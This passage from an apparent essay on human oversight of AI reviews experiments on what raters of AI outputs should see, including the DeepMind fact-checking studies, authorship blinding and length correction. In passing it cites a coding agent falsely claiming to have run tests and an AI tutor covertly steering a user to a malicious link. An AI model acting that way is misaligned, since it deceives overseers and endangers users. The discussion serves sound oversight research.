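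Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this on people choosing a principle for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and kept the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three bots that appeared to be other people. The four players' fields differed in tree density, so some could harvest much more than others. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible. The second principle helped the players who were already doing well, because their fields had more trees. Participants expected a bonus that grew with their own harvest. Some chose before learning which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards.

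In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In the second, which had 890 recruits and a plan registered in advance, they were 2.6 times as high. With an odds ratio of 2.6, support for a principle would rise from 50 to 72 per cent, for example. The third study, also large and registered in advance, replaced the written description of harvesting with a game in which participants steered a figure around a field, and the ratio was 2.2. In the fourth, participants knew that the other players were bots, so no human stood to benefit from their help. The ratio was still 4.5, although this result only just reached statistical significance.

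The fifth study found no significant effect. Its participants saw charts of what each principle would do, but the principles were labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B". Weidinger and colleagues think people may reason less about morality without a verbal description of the options. With 235 recruits, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. If the wording did matter, hiding people's positions was not enough to produce the effect by itself, and the phrase "most disadvantaged" contributed to it.

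The researchers also asked participants why they had chosen as they did. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, on a statistical measure of fit, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5 per cent for political views. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil prompts people to think about fairness. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off is likely to call the choice fair, whatever her actual reason.

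The experiment shows that hiding one fact can change which principle people pick for an AI system, but it doesn't measure whether they chose correctly. Weidinger and colleagues accept that such evidence can inform but not settle the debate about which principle is right.

### Does getting closer to ideal conditions help?

Someone who accepts ideal deliberation as a standard might argue that evaluators should see everything, as follows:

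1. The right verdict is the one an evaluator would reach under ideal conditions, which include full information.
2. The closer conditions are to the ideal, the closer verdicts will be to the ideal verdict.
3. Designers should therefore withhold nothing.

Premise 2 relies on a kind of reasoning that economists have known to be unsafe since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best. They showed that when one condition for an optimum can't be met, meeting more of the other conditions may make things worse. A standard example is a monopoly whose factory pollutes a river. In an ideal market, the firm would have competitors and would pay for the damage it did. If a government breaks up the monopoly without charging anyone for pollution, the river will get dirtier, because the new competitors will produce more than the monopolist, who had been limiting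 output to keep prices high.

Raters can be in a similar position. Suppose a developer wants raters to check 100 answers from a coding agent. Fifty are sound, 30 contain an error visible in the answer, and the other 20 look fine, but the agent's tool log shows that it never ran the tests it claims to have run. An ideal rater would read everything and take as much time as she needed, but the actual rater has ten minutes per answer.

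If she sees only the answers, she spends all ten minutes on the text and catches 27 of the 30 visible errors. She can't catch any of the 20 false claims, so she judges 77 answers correctly. If she also sees the logs, she tries to read both in the same ten minutes. She catches only 18 of the visible errors and 4 of the false claims, so she judges 72 answers correctly. With forty minutes per answer, she would do far better with the logs than without them.

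| Time per answer | Answer only | Answer and tool log |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 77 right | 72 right |
| Forty minutes | 79 right | 95 right |

An ideal rater would have both the logs and the time. Compared with the top-left cell of the table, giving the rater only the logs reduces her correct verdicts by five, giving her only more time adds two, and giving her both adds eighteen. Good's theorem doesn't rule out the drop from logs alone, because this rater opens the log simply because it is on the screen, while a rater who reasoned perfectly would leave it closed when it wasn't worth her time.

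The case refutes premise 2 as a general rule, but it doesn't show that withholding information usually helps. Lipsey and Lancaster's result removes the presumption that each separate step towards the ideal helps, so designers have to find out which steps help in their own circumstances. A rater with a whole afternoon and the right expertise may lack only information, in which case she should have it. A useful filter can also become harmful. If the developer later raised the time limit to forty minutes and kept the logs hidden out of habit, it would lose sixteen correct verdicts in every hundred.

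Political philosophers have a similar dispute about Rawls. *A Little Reality is a Dangerous Thing* describes the "bad effects criticism" that principles worked out for ideal conditions could have poor or even disastrous results in the actual world. People who make this criticism want theorists to start from the conditions people really face. A rule of showing raters everything is open to the same objection if the only argument for it is that an ideal rater would want to see everything.

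Defenders of ideal deliberation can accept all this without giving up their standard. Railton's definition refers to what a fully informed person would want her actual self to want, which may differ from what she would want for herself. The philosopher Michael Smith illustrates the difference with a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. If the player were calm and rational, he would shake his opponent's hand. But he is so furious that he will hit his opponent if he goes near him, so his calm self would advise him to leave the court. Similarly, an ideal rater with unlimited time would read the log but might advise the rater with ten minutes not to open it.

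### Judging a filter without already knowing the answer

If the goal is to reach the ideal verdict, a designer could justify a filter by showing that it moves raters' verdicts closer to it. But the designer seems to need to know the ideal verdict already to tell whether the filter moves raters closer or further away, and a designer who knew it wouldn't need raters.

Blinding avoids part of this difficulty. Suppose raters call a sentence accurate 80 per cent of the time when they think Gemini wrote it, and 60 per cent when they think a competitor did. An ideal judge would give the same verdict in both cases, so the designer knows that at least one figure is wrong without knowing whether the sentence is accurate. Hiding the name removes the inconsistency, although it may leave raters consistently mistaken. This works only if everyone agrees that the hidden fact is irrelevant. A designer who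 hides an assistant's reasoning can't claim that, because the reasoning may well bear on the answer.

The most direct solution is to test the filter on a sample of items with known answers, as Jain and colleagues did with their golden labels. The designer can then use the filter on items whose answers nobody knows. If raters are right about 80 per cent of the time, the test needs roughly 1,400 independent ratings under each display for a difference in accuracy of three percentage points to be twice its standard error.

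The larger risk is that items with known answers differ from the rest. Answers are usually known because people can check them, and raters need the least help with such items. Suppose raters get 85 per cent of the checkable items right when the assistant's verdict is hidden and 80 per cent when they see it, because it sometimes misleads them. On harder items, they get 55 per cent right without the verdict and 70 per cent with it. A designer who tests only the checkable items will hide the verdict everywhere, which lowers accuracy by fifteen percentage points on the harder items, where raters most need help. The designer could create harder test items by planting errors in difficult answers, but planted errors may be easier to find than those a model makes by itself.

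For judgements of value, the known items would have to be cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether a chatbot should mock a bereaved user. A filter that changed raters' minds about such a case would clearly be bad, but most filters will pass this test, including many that distort judgement in closer cases.

A designer can also give groups of raters differently filtered material and trust the verdicts on which the groups agree. One group might see the answer without the assistant's reasoning, another without the model's name, and a third with only half the quotations. If each group is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will agree on 37 per cent of the items, and will be right about 93 per cent of those. The designer can collect these verdicts without knowing the correct answers. Yudkowsky similarly wants his system to act only where people's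 extrapolated wishes agree.

The calculation depends heavily on the groups making independent errors. If all three groups are too impressed by fluent prose, they will agree on fluent mistakes, and their agreement will make the designer more confident in those mistakes. Any filter that leaves the fluent prose in place allows this error, so filters chosen for this purpose should remove different sources of error. A designer could also produce agreement by showing every group so little that they all accept everything. The comparison also doesn't identify which filter to prefer on the 63 per cent of items where the groups disagree, which are likely to include the hard ones.

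The remaining option is to ask the evaluators. A rater judges with the filter in place, then sees what the filter hid, and reports whether she stands by her verdict and whether she would want the same material hidden next time. She might change her verdict on a particular answer but still approve of the filter, because she knows she usually judges better with it.

Weidinger and colleagues ran a version of this test, which they call reflective endorsement. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle she would choose for another, hypothetical round. They focused on participants for whom the original principle would now mean a smaller harvest. Among these participants in the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made the same choice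 knowing their field. Those who had chosen to maximise the harvest mostly switched in both groups, with 29 and 33 per cent keeping their choice.

The result is evidence that choices made behind the veil depend less on self-interest, but the comparison exaggerates how much the veil strengthens people's commitment. Many who knew their field may have chosen to help the worst-off because they were badly off themselves, so it is unsurprising that they switched once that principle no longer benefited them. The second round was also hypothetical, and participants were told of a new position, not shown something hidden about the original choice. In the fourth and fifth studies, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

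Asking evaluators whether they approve of a filter has a further weakness when the filter hides material that would mislead them. Suppose a designer hides an assistant's verdict because raters follow it even when it is wrong. A rater who later sees the verdict will tend to follow it too, and conclude that the designer shouldn't have hidden it. Her disapproval would come from the error that the filter was meant to prevent. Evaluators can just as easily approve by mistake. People like to stand by what they have already said, and a process that changes someone's values can also make her grateful for the change, as a convert may be grateful for the sermon that converted her. Yudkowsky's added condition that people's volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" is circular in the same way, since the wish itself may need correcting.

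Combining the tests can help with some of these weaknesses. A rater could see her own scores on items with known answers, with and without the filter, before she says whether she wants it. The scores could give her a reason to approve a filter that felt unhelpful or reject one that felt comfortable. Evaluators who had never used the filter could answer the same question, since they would have no earlier verdict to defend. The designer still has to assume that the scored items resemble the others, but can state that assumption and test it on new items as their answers become known.

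Yudkowsky warns that someone helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too keen to run others' lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's objection is final. A designer goes against this warning if she overrules a rater's informed objection on the grounds that the rater's ideal self would have approved.

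### Whether there is a single ideal verdict

So far, this section has treated the ideal verdict as fixed, even if designers may not know it. Several philosophers argue that questions of value may have no single ideal verdict, because what a fully informed person would conclude depends on how she became informed.

Brandt's treatment requires people to represent the facts vividly, but Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in words, pictures or figures, and these can move a person differently. The Harvard professor might prefer Los Angeles after looking at photographs of the coast, and Harvard after reading a table of house prices and commuting times. Showing him every representation doesn't solve this, because he would still see them in some order and with some emphasis. Brandt would need a reason beyond the facts themselves for calling one of these presentations ideal.

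Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, asks how an idealised person could learn what very different lives are like. To know what it is like to live in a village and never have heard of cities, she seems to need to live that way herself. If she lives the possible lives in turn and remembers them all, she will already remember cities when she comes to the village, and can't experience it as the villager does. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end, she will have assessments made by people who valued different things, and no obvious way to combine them. As Murphy quotes him, Sobel holds that the limitations the account idealises away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

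Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices, such as between a religious life and a secular one, where what a person comes to value depends on which she chooses. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, sets out two objections. First, a person may not care what her fully informed self wants. For example, the informed self needs empathy to understand how her bluntness hurts her friends, and the actual person may lack that empathy and so be indifferent to the informed self's wishes. Second, a fully informed self may be impossible. Someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness would have to change so completely between them that she would have no settled personality left with which to prefer either.

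Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that such an adviser is impossible. He adds that Rosati's objections apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. An account that required her to know everything she is capable of knowing might avoid them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full information more directly. He counts a person's ideals about who she wants to become as part of what already motivates her, so an informed self that started from those ideals would be less alien to her.

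Even if an informed self stays recognisable, its judgements may depend on the order in which it learned things. Suppose two people are training to judge what a chatbot should refuse to discuss. One spends a month reading memoirs by censored writers, then a month reading accounts by victims of harassment. The other reads the same books in the opposite order. The first may read the victims' accounts as a defender of free speech looking for exceptions, and the second may read the writers' memoirs as someone already committed to protecting victims. If they end up disagreeing, neither can accuse the other of missing a fact, because they have the same information. Longer reflection might bring them together, but they could also disagree about how to conduct it, and a procedure for settling that disagreement would need its own justification.

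Defenders of ideal deliberation can hope that people would converge if they reflected for long enough, but nobody has the evidence to promise it. They can more modestly reply that a standard can be useful without settling every case, just as the word "bald" is useful even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. Whichever order our two trainees read in, neither is likely to conclude that a chatbot should help a stalker find his victim. Ideal deliberation may therefore be better at ruling out verdicts than at choosing between those that remain. Yudkowsky gives his extrapolated selves a similar role. He would let them say "stop" even when they are too distant for people to understand, but would require much more agreement before following a specific instruction.

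For evaluators, this weakens the case for full disclosure as well as the case for filters. A designer who shows raters everything still has to choose an order and a format, and if those choices affect the verdict, full disclosure doesn't lead to one answer either. The designer can at least measure the effect of order by randomising it and comparing the results. If 65 per cent of raters prefer a reply when the objections to it come first, and 45 per cent when they come last, reporting an average preference of 55 per cent would hide the instability. It would be more honest to record that raters have no settled view of the reply, and to avoid training the system strongly in either direction.

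### Can a judgement of value be accurate?

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise at all if there is no independent truth for the ideal judge to discover. People charge a watch's battery because a working watch is more likely to match the time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would be no defect. Ideal conditions make sense for the Curie sentence for the same reason, since a careful and well-informed rater is more likely to discover what the committee honoured. But in accounts like Brandt's, the ideal judge's response is what makes something good, so Brandt can't defend his conditions by saying they help the judge discover what is good, and has to defend them in some other way.

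One position in the debate over human oversight of AI is that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. Nothing is a human value unless people hold it, and an AI's action isn't aligned with human values if nobody would endorse it under the best conditions. Raters can still be inaccurate about their own values, for example because they are rushed, poorly paid or unfamiliar with the subject, so it makes sense to improve the conditions in which they judge. This could be done through deliberation, expert judgement, or AI assistance that points out the consequences of what people have said. For example, people writing principles for an AI system might first answer and discuss a series of questions. The AI would draft principles from their answers, they would criticise the draft, and the AI would object where their criticisms contradicted each other or what they had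 said earlier.

The opposing position accepts that the standard comes from humans but rejects greater accuracy as the goal. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions depend on what they read and how someone frames the arguments. Some people also see their quick reactions as an important part of who they are and wouldn't consider it an improvement to correct them. On this view, AI developers should look for an account of human values that holds up despite people's inconsistency and disagreement, instead of trying to remove either. If a system could reliably predict what a review committee would say, the committee might not need to meet, and skipping the meeting could be safer because someone might manipulate the members there.

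The prediction argument leads back to the circularity problem. Nobody could know the predictions were reliable without comparing them with the verdicts of some real committees, and those verdicts would depend on what the members had seen. Each prediction would also apply only to a particular set of documents, so someone would still have to choose the documents. That choice would now be made inside a simulation, where the people it affects would find it harder to notice.

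If value judgements can be more or less accurate, a filter could improve them, and the tests described above could provide evidence that it had. If they can't, a filter that changes which reply raters consider kinder has merely changed the result, and the designer needs another reason for preferring the new result, such as fairness or the raters' consent.

Many value judgements include a factual part, which can be accurate or inaccurate on either view. A rater may prefer a reply to a bereaved user because it promises that the grief will pass within six months. If she learned that grief often lasts much longer, she might think the promise cruel. A filter that hid this fact from her would make her judgement less accurate, even if there is no fact about how much kindness should weigh against honesty.

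## Experiments on showing raters less

Filters are easiest to test on factual sentences, because researchers can compare raters' judgements with known answers. In the largest such test, a Google DeepMind experiment, Jain and colleagues showed different groups of raters different parts of one AI assistant's output. The results support hiding the assistant's conclusions from inexperienced raters on sentences that are difficult for the assistant. They don't show that hiding conclusions always helps, and the advantage of the best display disappeared once raters had practised.

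### The DeepMind fact-checking experiments

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the golden label. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on human-written fact-checks to serve as the assistant. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

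On the whole set, the assistant was right 87.7 per cent of the time, while people recruited through an online site, working without it, were right 75.1 per cent of the time. On the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62 per cent or less, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore send those 280 sentences to people and let the assistant decide the rest. Jain and colleagues asked whether the assistant could still help people on those 280.

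The researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone. Eight saw different combinations of the assistant's search results, evidence (the quotations it had selected), reasoning, judgements and confidence. The tenth saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were in, Bridgers (2024) explained that an overall score isn't enough to compare such displays, because an assistant can raise average accuracy while making raters less accurate than they would have been alone whenever it is wrong. The researchers therefore also scored each group separately on the sentences the assistant had got right and those it had got wrong.

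| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

These are averages for individual raters, not majority votes. The 45 per cent follows from the other figures in its row. Jain and colleagues report the unassisted score as 69.3 per cent beside one chart but 67.3 per cent in their statistical appendix. Only the lower figure fits the split between right and wrong verdicts, so evidence seems to have raised accuracy by six percentage points, not four.

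Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and judgements moved towards its verdict whether or not it was correct. Compared with raters working alone, they scored about 15 points higher when the assistant was right and about 16 points lower when it was wrong, which shows over-reliance. Raters who saw only search results and evidence scored 8 points higher when the assistant was right. They also scored slightly higher when it was wrong, though that difference could easily be chance.

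Which display is better depends on how often the assistant is right. If raters kept responding as they do in the table, the fuller display would do better than the evidence-only display once the assistant was right on about 74 per cent of the sentences. A developer would rarely reach that point, because when the AI was confident, it was more accurate by itself than with any kind of human rater. Showing only the evidence suits this experiment because the researchers had already removed the sentences on which the assistant's conclusions were most trustworthy.

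The finding of over-reliance is better supported than the finding that hiding the reasoning raises overall accuracy. When raters saw reasoning and judgements, the fall in their accuracy on cases the assistant got wrong had a p-value below 0.001. The overall gain from showing evidence alone had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group, and a standard correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. Evidence alone did significantly better than only two of the other displays, the one with opposing cases and the one with a judgement and a confidence figure but no reasoning.

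Raters who followed bad reasoning might have had no incentive to check it. Jain and colleagues tested this by offering some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80 per cent of the time. The bonus raised the accuracy of unassisted raters on the sentences the assistant got wrong from about 61 to 67 per cent, so they did try harder. But raters who saw the reasoning and judgements relied on them too much even with a bonus. Among raters with a bonus, the advantage of seeing evidence over having no assistance shrank to 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

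Raters took longer with every form of assistance than with none, and longest with search results alone, so saving time doesn't explain why the filter worked, either. The more likely explanation is that raters could check quotations but were inclined to agree with a finished argument.

### The combined system and practised raters

To measure the accuracy of the whole arrangement, the researchers collected more ratings from 264 people using the evidence-only display. They kept the AI's verdict for the 1,638 sentences above the confidence threshold and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280. Of those 280, the AI alone got about 169 right, majority votes of unassisted raters about 200, and majority votes of raters who saw evidence about 237. Over all 1,918 sentences, accuracy was 87.7 per cent for the AI alone, 89.3 per cent for the AI combined with unassisted raters, and 91.3 per cent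 for the AI combined with raters who saw evidence.

This success is unusual, because most studies of people working with a more accurate AI find that the team does worse than the AI alone. But the comparison between the last two figures is biased towards the evidence display, because the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, when the task was new to the raters, while people who had already taken part could join the follow-up. The researchers also chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, and they acknowledge that they had no separate data for this.

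A third wave allowed a fairer comparison, using the same pool of raters, who by now had practice, with an average of 471 people per display. Their unassisted accuracy on the difficult sentences had risen from 67.3 to 74.1 per cent. The combined system scored 90.5 per cent with evidence and 90.3 per cent without it, which was no longer a clear difference. The fullest display, which showed reasoning, judgements and confidence, lowered raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent.

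Some of the improvement between waves may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Whatever the cause, a developer who tested the evidence display on new raters and then kept it for years would soon be paying for slower work with no gain in accuracy. The third wave is less of a problem for filtering itself. Practised raters no longer needed the assistant, but they did worse with its whole output than with none of it, so the argument for hiding its conclusions from them is at least as strong as before.

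### When the assistant is wrong but its evidence is right

Jain and colleagues point out a weakness in how they measured over-reliance. They sorted sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was correct, but the assistant can present sound evidence and still reach a wrong verdict. In the Curie example, the assistant might quote the passage that links radium to the 1911 prize and still call the sentence about 1903 accurate. A rater who saw only the quotations could notice the date and mark the sentence inaccurate. Jain and colleagues would count her as having resisted a mistaken assistant, although everything she saw from it was true and useful.

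The average for sentences with wrong verdicts could therefore hide harm. Suppose the evidence was sound for half of those sentences and misleading for the other half, and raters who saw it got 75 per cent of the first half right and 53 per cent of the second. The average would be the observed 64 per cent, but raters would have lost more than eight points on the misleading half. Sorting the sentences by the quality of the evidence would show whether this happened. Until someone does so, the result supports showing quotations from an assistant that searches honestly and sometimes reasons badly. The experiment didn't include an assistant that selects quotations to win approval, which is a different danger.

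Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested assistance on a much wider range of material. Their 1,886 questions came from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long stories, logic puzzles, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI they used, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent for a majority vote of people without specialist training. These figures leave out one source that GPT-5-mini answered almost perfectly.

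In one condition, raters saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The researchers tried this on questions where the model had little confidence and reported results for 122 of them. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 per cent without assistance to 38.3 per cent with it. On the 46 questions where the model's own answer was right, accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On the other 76, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. About two thirds of the total gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. A rater who copied the model's answer every time would have scored 37.7 per cent, almost as much as the raters scored with its help.

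Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but they mean something weaker than Jain and colleagues do. Their raters did no worse with the model's suggestions than without them, even when its main answer was wrong, but they didn't benefit much either. Their handling of bad suggestions is a clearer sign of a problem. When the main answer was wrong, raters adopted a suggestion 61 per cent of the time and were right in only 22 per cent of those cases, against 28.9 per cent when they rejected the suggestions. Adopting a suggestion could still be right because the second one was sometimes correct, but raters tended to settle on the first and discount the second. However, the condition had only 46 raters, and they may have rejected suggestions mainly on questions they found easier.

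In both experiments, people found it easier to accept a correct answer than to catch a wrong one, but the results differ on how much a developer can gain by dividing the work. On Xu and colleagues' main test set of 952 questions, combining people and AI scored only 0.4 points higher than the AI alone, too little for a study of this size to detect reliably. The model was wrong and the human majority right on just 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. On the deception transcripts, its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The DeepMind arrangement depends on that separation, so a filter designed for low-confidence cases would not reach the cases where these raters most needed it.

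In another condition, the model split each question into smaller tasks, answered those it was confident about, and passed the rest to people. The model's choice of tasks therefore filtered what people paid attention to. This method seemed to help with questions that chained together several facts, since people could look up each one. It failed on every deception transcript in the test, though there were only a handful. In one of them, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model turned this into ten tasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so even careful answers to all ten could not settle that question.

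Xu and colleagues had also removed the AI's explicit reasoning from these transcripts, because both people and AI found the deception too easy to detect when the reasoning was included. This made the test harder, but it also shows how much a filter can reduce accuracy when it hides material that would have revealed the answer.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

An assistant's reasoning is relevant to the verdict, so hiding it always risks losing useful information. Blinding carries less of this risk because it hides a fact that should not influence the verdict.

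Medicine has the longest experience with showing raters less. In many clinical trials, the person who judges whether a patient has improved doesn't know which treatment the patient received. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same kind of outcome, usually a subjective one. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by an average of 36 per cent. A larger review in 2020 by Helene Moustgaard and colleagues compared trials that used blinded assessors with similar trials that didn't, and found no average difference. The earlier review's comparison was more direct because both groups of assessors worked within the same trials, but the later review is a reason not to assume that the bias is large everywhere.

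A label can bias evaluators of AI outputs in much the same way. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and AI models chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. Without labels, people chose the AI-written passage 55.3 per cent of the time and the AI models chose it 49.4 per cent of the time. Labels naming the author changed people's choices. These labels set GPT-4 against famous names such as the French writer Raymond Queneau, so people might have been responding to fame. The researchers repeated the experiment with "an award-winning AI" against "a human", and again with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found a bias of similar size both times.

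Such studies need to hold the text constant, because human and AI texts usually differ in more than their origin. *Know Your Author* (2026) gave readers stories all written by one AI and randomly labelled them as human-written, AI-written or neither, so any difference in ratings must come from the label. The paper suggests one reason a label might affect ratings, which is that people often take effort as a sign of quality and may assume an AI story took seconds to produce. Effort might reasonably matter to a reader choosing a story to recommend, but a rater asked which story is better written has no reason to consider it, and her rating will be more useful if she doesn't know whether a human or an AI wrote each story.

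Hiding authorship from raters can also conflict with a duty to disclose it. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers scientific papers that were identical except for a statement about how the authors had used AI. It found no evidence of bias when the statement described AI only as an assistant, but it discusses a penalty for work done by an AI agent. If reviewers mark down honest statements, researchers have a reason to understate what the AI did, and they already use AI more than they declare.

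A journal could publish the statement of how a paper was produced but hide it from the reviewer who scores the work. The reviewer would then judge the content, while the editor, who oversees the process, would still know. AI developers could do the same, since raters don't need to know which model wrote an answer, even though safety staff do. Doubt about AI-generated research can still be justified, for example if agents invent results more often than people do. Authorship would then be evidence of how likely an error is, and hiding it from the person checking for errors would withhold relevant information rather than just prevent bias. The journal could ask one reviewer to score the argument blind and another to check the data knowing who or what produced them.

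### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A designer can delay the AI's verdict instead of hiding it. The rater records her own judgement, then sees the AI's and decides whether to change hers. She eventually sees everything, so the designer can't be accused of withholding information. Buçinca and colleagues tested designs of this kind in 2021, and Jain and colleagues cite that work as evidence that making an initial decision can reduce over-reliance by getting people to think before they see the advice.

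In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) present software for reviewing documents such as academic papers and tender proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can open the AI's. The software then shows the two side by side, points out the differences, and links each of the AI's claims to a passage in the document. They demonstrate the tool on a single paper but don't measure whether evaluating the document first makes reviewers more accurate.

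Recording a rater's judgement before she sees the AI's advice shows how the advice affected her, even if recording it doesn't change her final judgement. Suppose she gets 70 of 100 sentences right alone. After seeing the AI's verdicts, she corrects 12 mistakes and abandons 8 correct answers, and so finishes with 74. The four-point gain suggests a modest benefit, but comparing her two sets of answers shows that the AI misled her on 8 sentences, which the designer can examine to find out why. The designer can also use the first judgements, which the AI didn't influence, to check whether people and AI make the same mistakes.

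The drawback is that people become attached to their first answers. Xu and colleagues found questions about long stories on which raters rejected a correct suggestion, apparently because they had already formed a strong opinion from their own reading. Writing that opinion down, which they hadn't been asked to do, might well have made it harder to give up. The delay should therefore help when raters more often accept too much from an AI, as those who saw the full DeepMind output did, but it could make things worse when they more often give the AI too little weight, as participants in the GPT-4o fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues did. Reading each item twice also takes time that the designer could use for a second rater.

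### Correcting the ratings instead of the display

Length and formatting are harder to hide than a name. A designer can strip out headings and bold type before a rater sees an answer, but can't shorten the answer without rewriting it. A statistical correction adjusts the ratings afterwards, without changing what the rater sees.

The method extends the rule that reward models use to predict preferences. Instead of explaining each choice only by the difference in quality between two answers, the analyst adds a term for the difference in length:

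log odds that raters prefer A to B = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

The analyst estimates c from many comparisons, then calculates what the preference would have been if the answers had been equally long. Suppose raters prefer model A to model B 65 per cent of the time, and A's answers are on average 200 words longer. If each extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the log odds, length accounts for 0.4 of the observed log odds of 0.62, which is most of A's apparent lead. The corrected preference is about 55 per cent.

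In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues applied a correction like this to AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI grader compares models' answers. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's results and human votes on the website Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Human voters also like long answers, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the correction recovers true quality. Chatbot Arena later introduced a similar adjustment for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text.

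A correction can be reversed, which is its main advantage over a filter. The analyst keeps the original ratings, can publish both versions, and can change the formula if it is wrong. With a filter, nobody can recover what a rater would have said about the material she never saw. But a formula that corrects for length doesn't separate padding from substance. If longer answers are better because they include a necessary warning, the correction will remove part of the credit they deserve. The analyst can reduce this problem by having raters compare padded and unpadded versions of the same answer, which separates the effect of length from that of content.

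The correction also can't recover what a rater overlooked. If she misses a false claim because the prose is fluent, her rating doesn't reflect that claim. Lowering the scores of all fluent answers by the same amount would make the average more accurate, but would also penalise the sound ones. To catch the error, she would have needed to read the answer differently, perhaps as a list of plain claims. Correction therefore works best for a steady preference that raters apply to every answer, while changing the display is more promising when style makes them overlook something.

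### Steering raters towards what the algorithm assumes

The experiments so far were designed to bring raters closer to a right answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make raters' choices fit the formula that a training algorithm would use to interpret them, which is the closest anyone has come to testing deliberate steering of evaluators. In their driving game, the number shown to subjects determined whether they leaned towards counting points or judging the driver's decisions.

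The researchers argue that they changed only how people expressed their preferences, because they had taught every subject the same scoring rules beforehand. Steering could then help training by removing a misunderstanding. If a subject chooses the better decision but the algorithm assumes she chose the higher score, it will infer her values incorrectly. When the display matched the algorithm's assumption, the algorithm was usually more likely to learn scoring rules that led to near-optimal driving than when it learned from unsteered choices.

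However, closer agreement with the formula didn't guarantee that the algorithm learned better. Subjects whom the researchers trained to count points followed that method closely, yet the algorithm learned comparatively poorly from their choices. The researchers attribute this to the method, since point totals over short stretches can leave the underlying scoring rules ambiguous. In the follow-up, training in judging decisions didn't carry over to a new game, but the algorithm still learned more from those subjects' choices than from the untrained group's. Each of these conditions had only ten subjects, so the details may not hold up, but a designer who measured only whether raters complied would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

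Rewording the question took less effort, but its effects were less predictable. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved subjects slightly towards counting points. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping that they would consider both the points and where the car ended up. The wording did not significantly increase this, but it significantly moved people towards judging the quality of decisions, which a different question was meant to encourage.

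The researchers pushed a standard of comparison rather than a particular stretch of driving, so none of this is skewing in the strict sense. The distinction is less clear when a designer knows in advance which option each standard favours. A company whose chatbot writes long answers could ask raters which of two replies is "more thorough" because its own model would win. The wording would be the same for every pair and mention no model, but the choice of question would still be a form of skewing, and a reader of the rating form couldn't detect it without knowing how the same raters answer other questions.

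The researchers also had an advantage over most evaluators because they had set the game's scoring rules themselves, so they could check whether steering helped the algorithm recover them. Nobody has a similar set of rules for what makes a reply to a bereaved user kind. If a new question changes which reply raters prefer, they may have expressed the same values more clearly or applied different ones, and the ratings alone don't show which.

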